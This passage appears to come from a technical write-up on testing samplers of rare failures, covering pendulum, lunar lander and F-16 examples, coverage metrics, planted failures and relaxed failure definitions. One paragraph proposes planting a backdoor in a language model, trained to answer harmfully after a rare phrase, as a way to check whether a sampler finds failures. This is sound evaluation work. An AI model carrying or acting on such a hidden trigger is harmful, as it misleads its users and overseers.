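| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | 6 ± 10 |

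The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were about half the true value, yet they varied by only about five percentage points. Repeated splitting runs can similarly agree with each other after losing the same mode.

The state-dependent sampler produced pendulum failures in both directions. It learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so a small random tilt at the start determined the direction of failure. In the aircraft problem, it sampled approaches from above and below about equally, while the cross-entropy method sampled those from below more often.

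The reference values come from ten million direct simulations each, which would contain about 200 pendulum failures. That leaves an uncertainty of 7%, so the 4% error doesn't show a real bias. The sampler draws from a single normal distribution at each state, so it can't make two opposite disturbances likely without also making those in between likely. It can also miss a failure mode that its training runs never come near.

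### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains one to produce sequences of disturbances, given a number that specifies how close to failure the run should come. In each round, the method generates disturbances for targets between the current threshold and failure, simulates the resulting runs, and moves the threshold closer to failure. It then retrains the model on all the runs so far that met the previous threshold.

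The diffusion study compares the results with 1,000 true failures per system from direct simulation. Coverage is the proportion of true failures that have a generated run closer than their fifth-nearest other true failure. With equal numbers of true and generated failures, a perfect sampler would have about 97% coverage, because a true failure's five nearest neighbors would all be true failures with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Density measures how closely the generated runs resemble true failures, and would be about 1 for a perfect sampler.

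The table also includes adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure.

| System | Method | Runs that fail | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% | 0.65 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | none |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 0.11 |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 98% | 0.89 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% | 0.74 |
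| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% | 0.16 |

The lander has two failure modes, in which errors in its readings make it drift to one side or the other. Adaptive stress testing produced the highest share of failures, but those failures resembled only 3% of the true ones. A high share of failures is therefore poor evidence that a sampler has covered the failure distribution.

The diffusion model used 100,000 simulations of the lander. Collecting the true failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Failures were more common in the other systems, and collecting them took less than five days per system.

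Neither measure shows whether the modes appear in the right proportions, and neither did the coverage score in the earlier Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tests. The generated failures can serve as good starting points for chains, but the diffusion study doesn't estimate a failure probability.

### Planted failures

A tester can check a sampler by adding failures whose probability is known. In the crosswind example, the test program could also count any landing with a crosswind between −3.9 and −3.8 as a failure. This range has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ under the normal distribution, so the estimated failure rate should rise by that amount. If every chain stays in the upper tail, the estimate doesn't change, and the tester learns that the sampler misses failures in the lower tail.

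A tester can roughly estimate a sampler's reliability by planting many failures. If the sampler finds all of 59 independently planted failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of failures of that kind. This applies to real failures only if they are no harder to find than the planted ones. If the sampler follows a measure of closeness to failure, the tester also has to decide how that measure changes near each planted failure. Gradual change makes the failure easy to find, so testing whether the sampler can find failures without warning signs requires a sudden change.

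Developers could plant a failure in a language model by training it to give a harmful answer after a rare phrase. If they know how often the phrase occurs in the input distribution, they know how much the failure rate should rise. But a sampler that finds such phrases may miss failures that depend on the meaning of a whole conversation.

### Comparison with direct counts

Direct sampling gives the most convincing check when failures are common enough to count, as in Wu and Hilton's test on very small language models. The tester should compare the proportions of different failures as well as the total rate. With 100 independent failures, the standard error of a 70% share is 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to show that chains with half their draws in each tail have the wrong proportions.

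When real failures are too rare to find by direct simulation, the tester can relax the definition of failure. Suppose a crosswind above 3 or below −3.2 now counts as a failure. About one landing in 500 fails, so 100,000 direct simulations give about 200 failures, a third of them in the lower tail. Chains that start in the upper tail with steps of standard deviation 1 still get stuck there, and comparing them with the direct simulations shows that they miss the lower tail.

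The relaxed failures have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the tester uses the misleading score and counts any landing that scores above −1 as a relaxed failure. This includes crosswinds above 3 but, on the other side, only those below −4.13. The lower tail then holds about 1% of the relaxed failures instead of 30%. In 100,000 landings, the tester would expect about two relaxed failures there, and would see none about 17% of the time.
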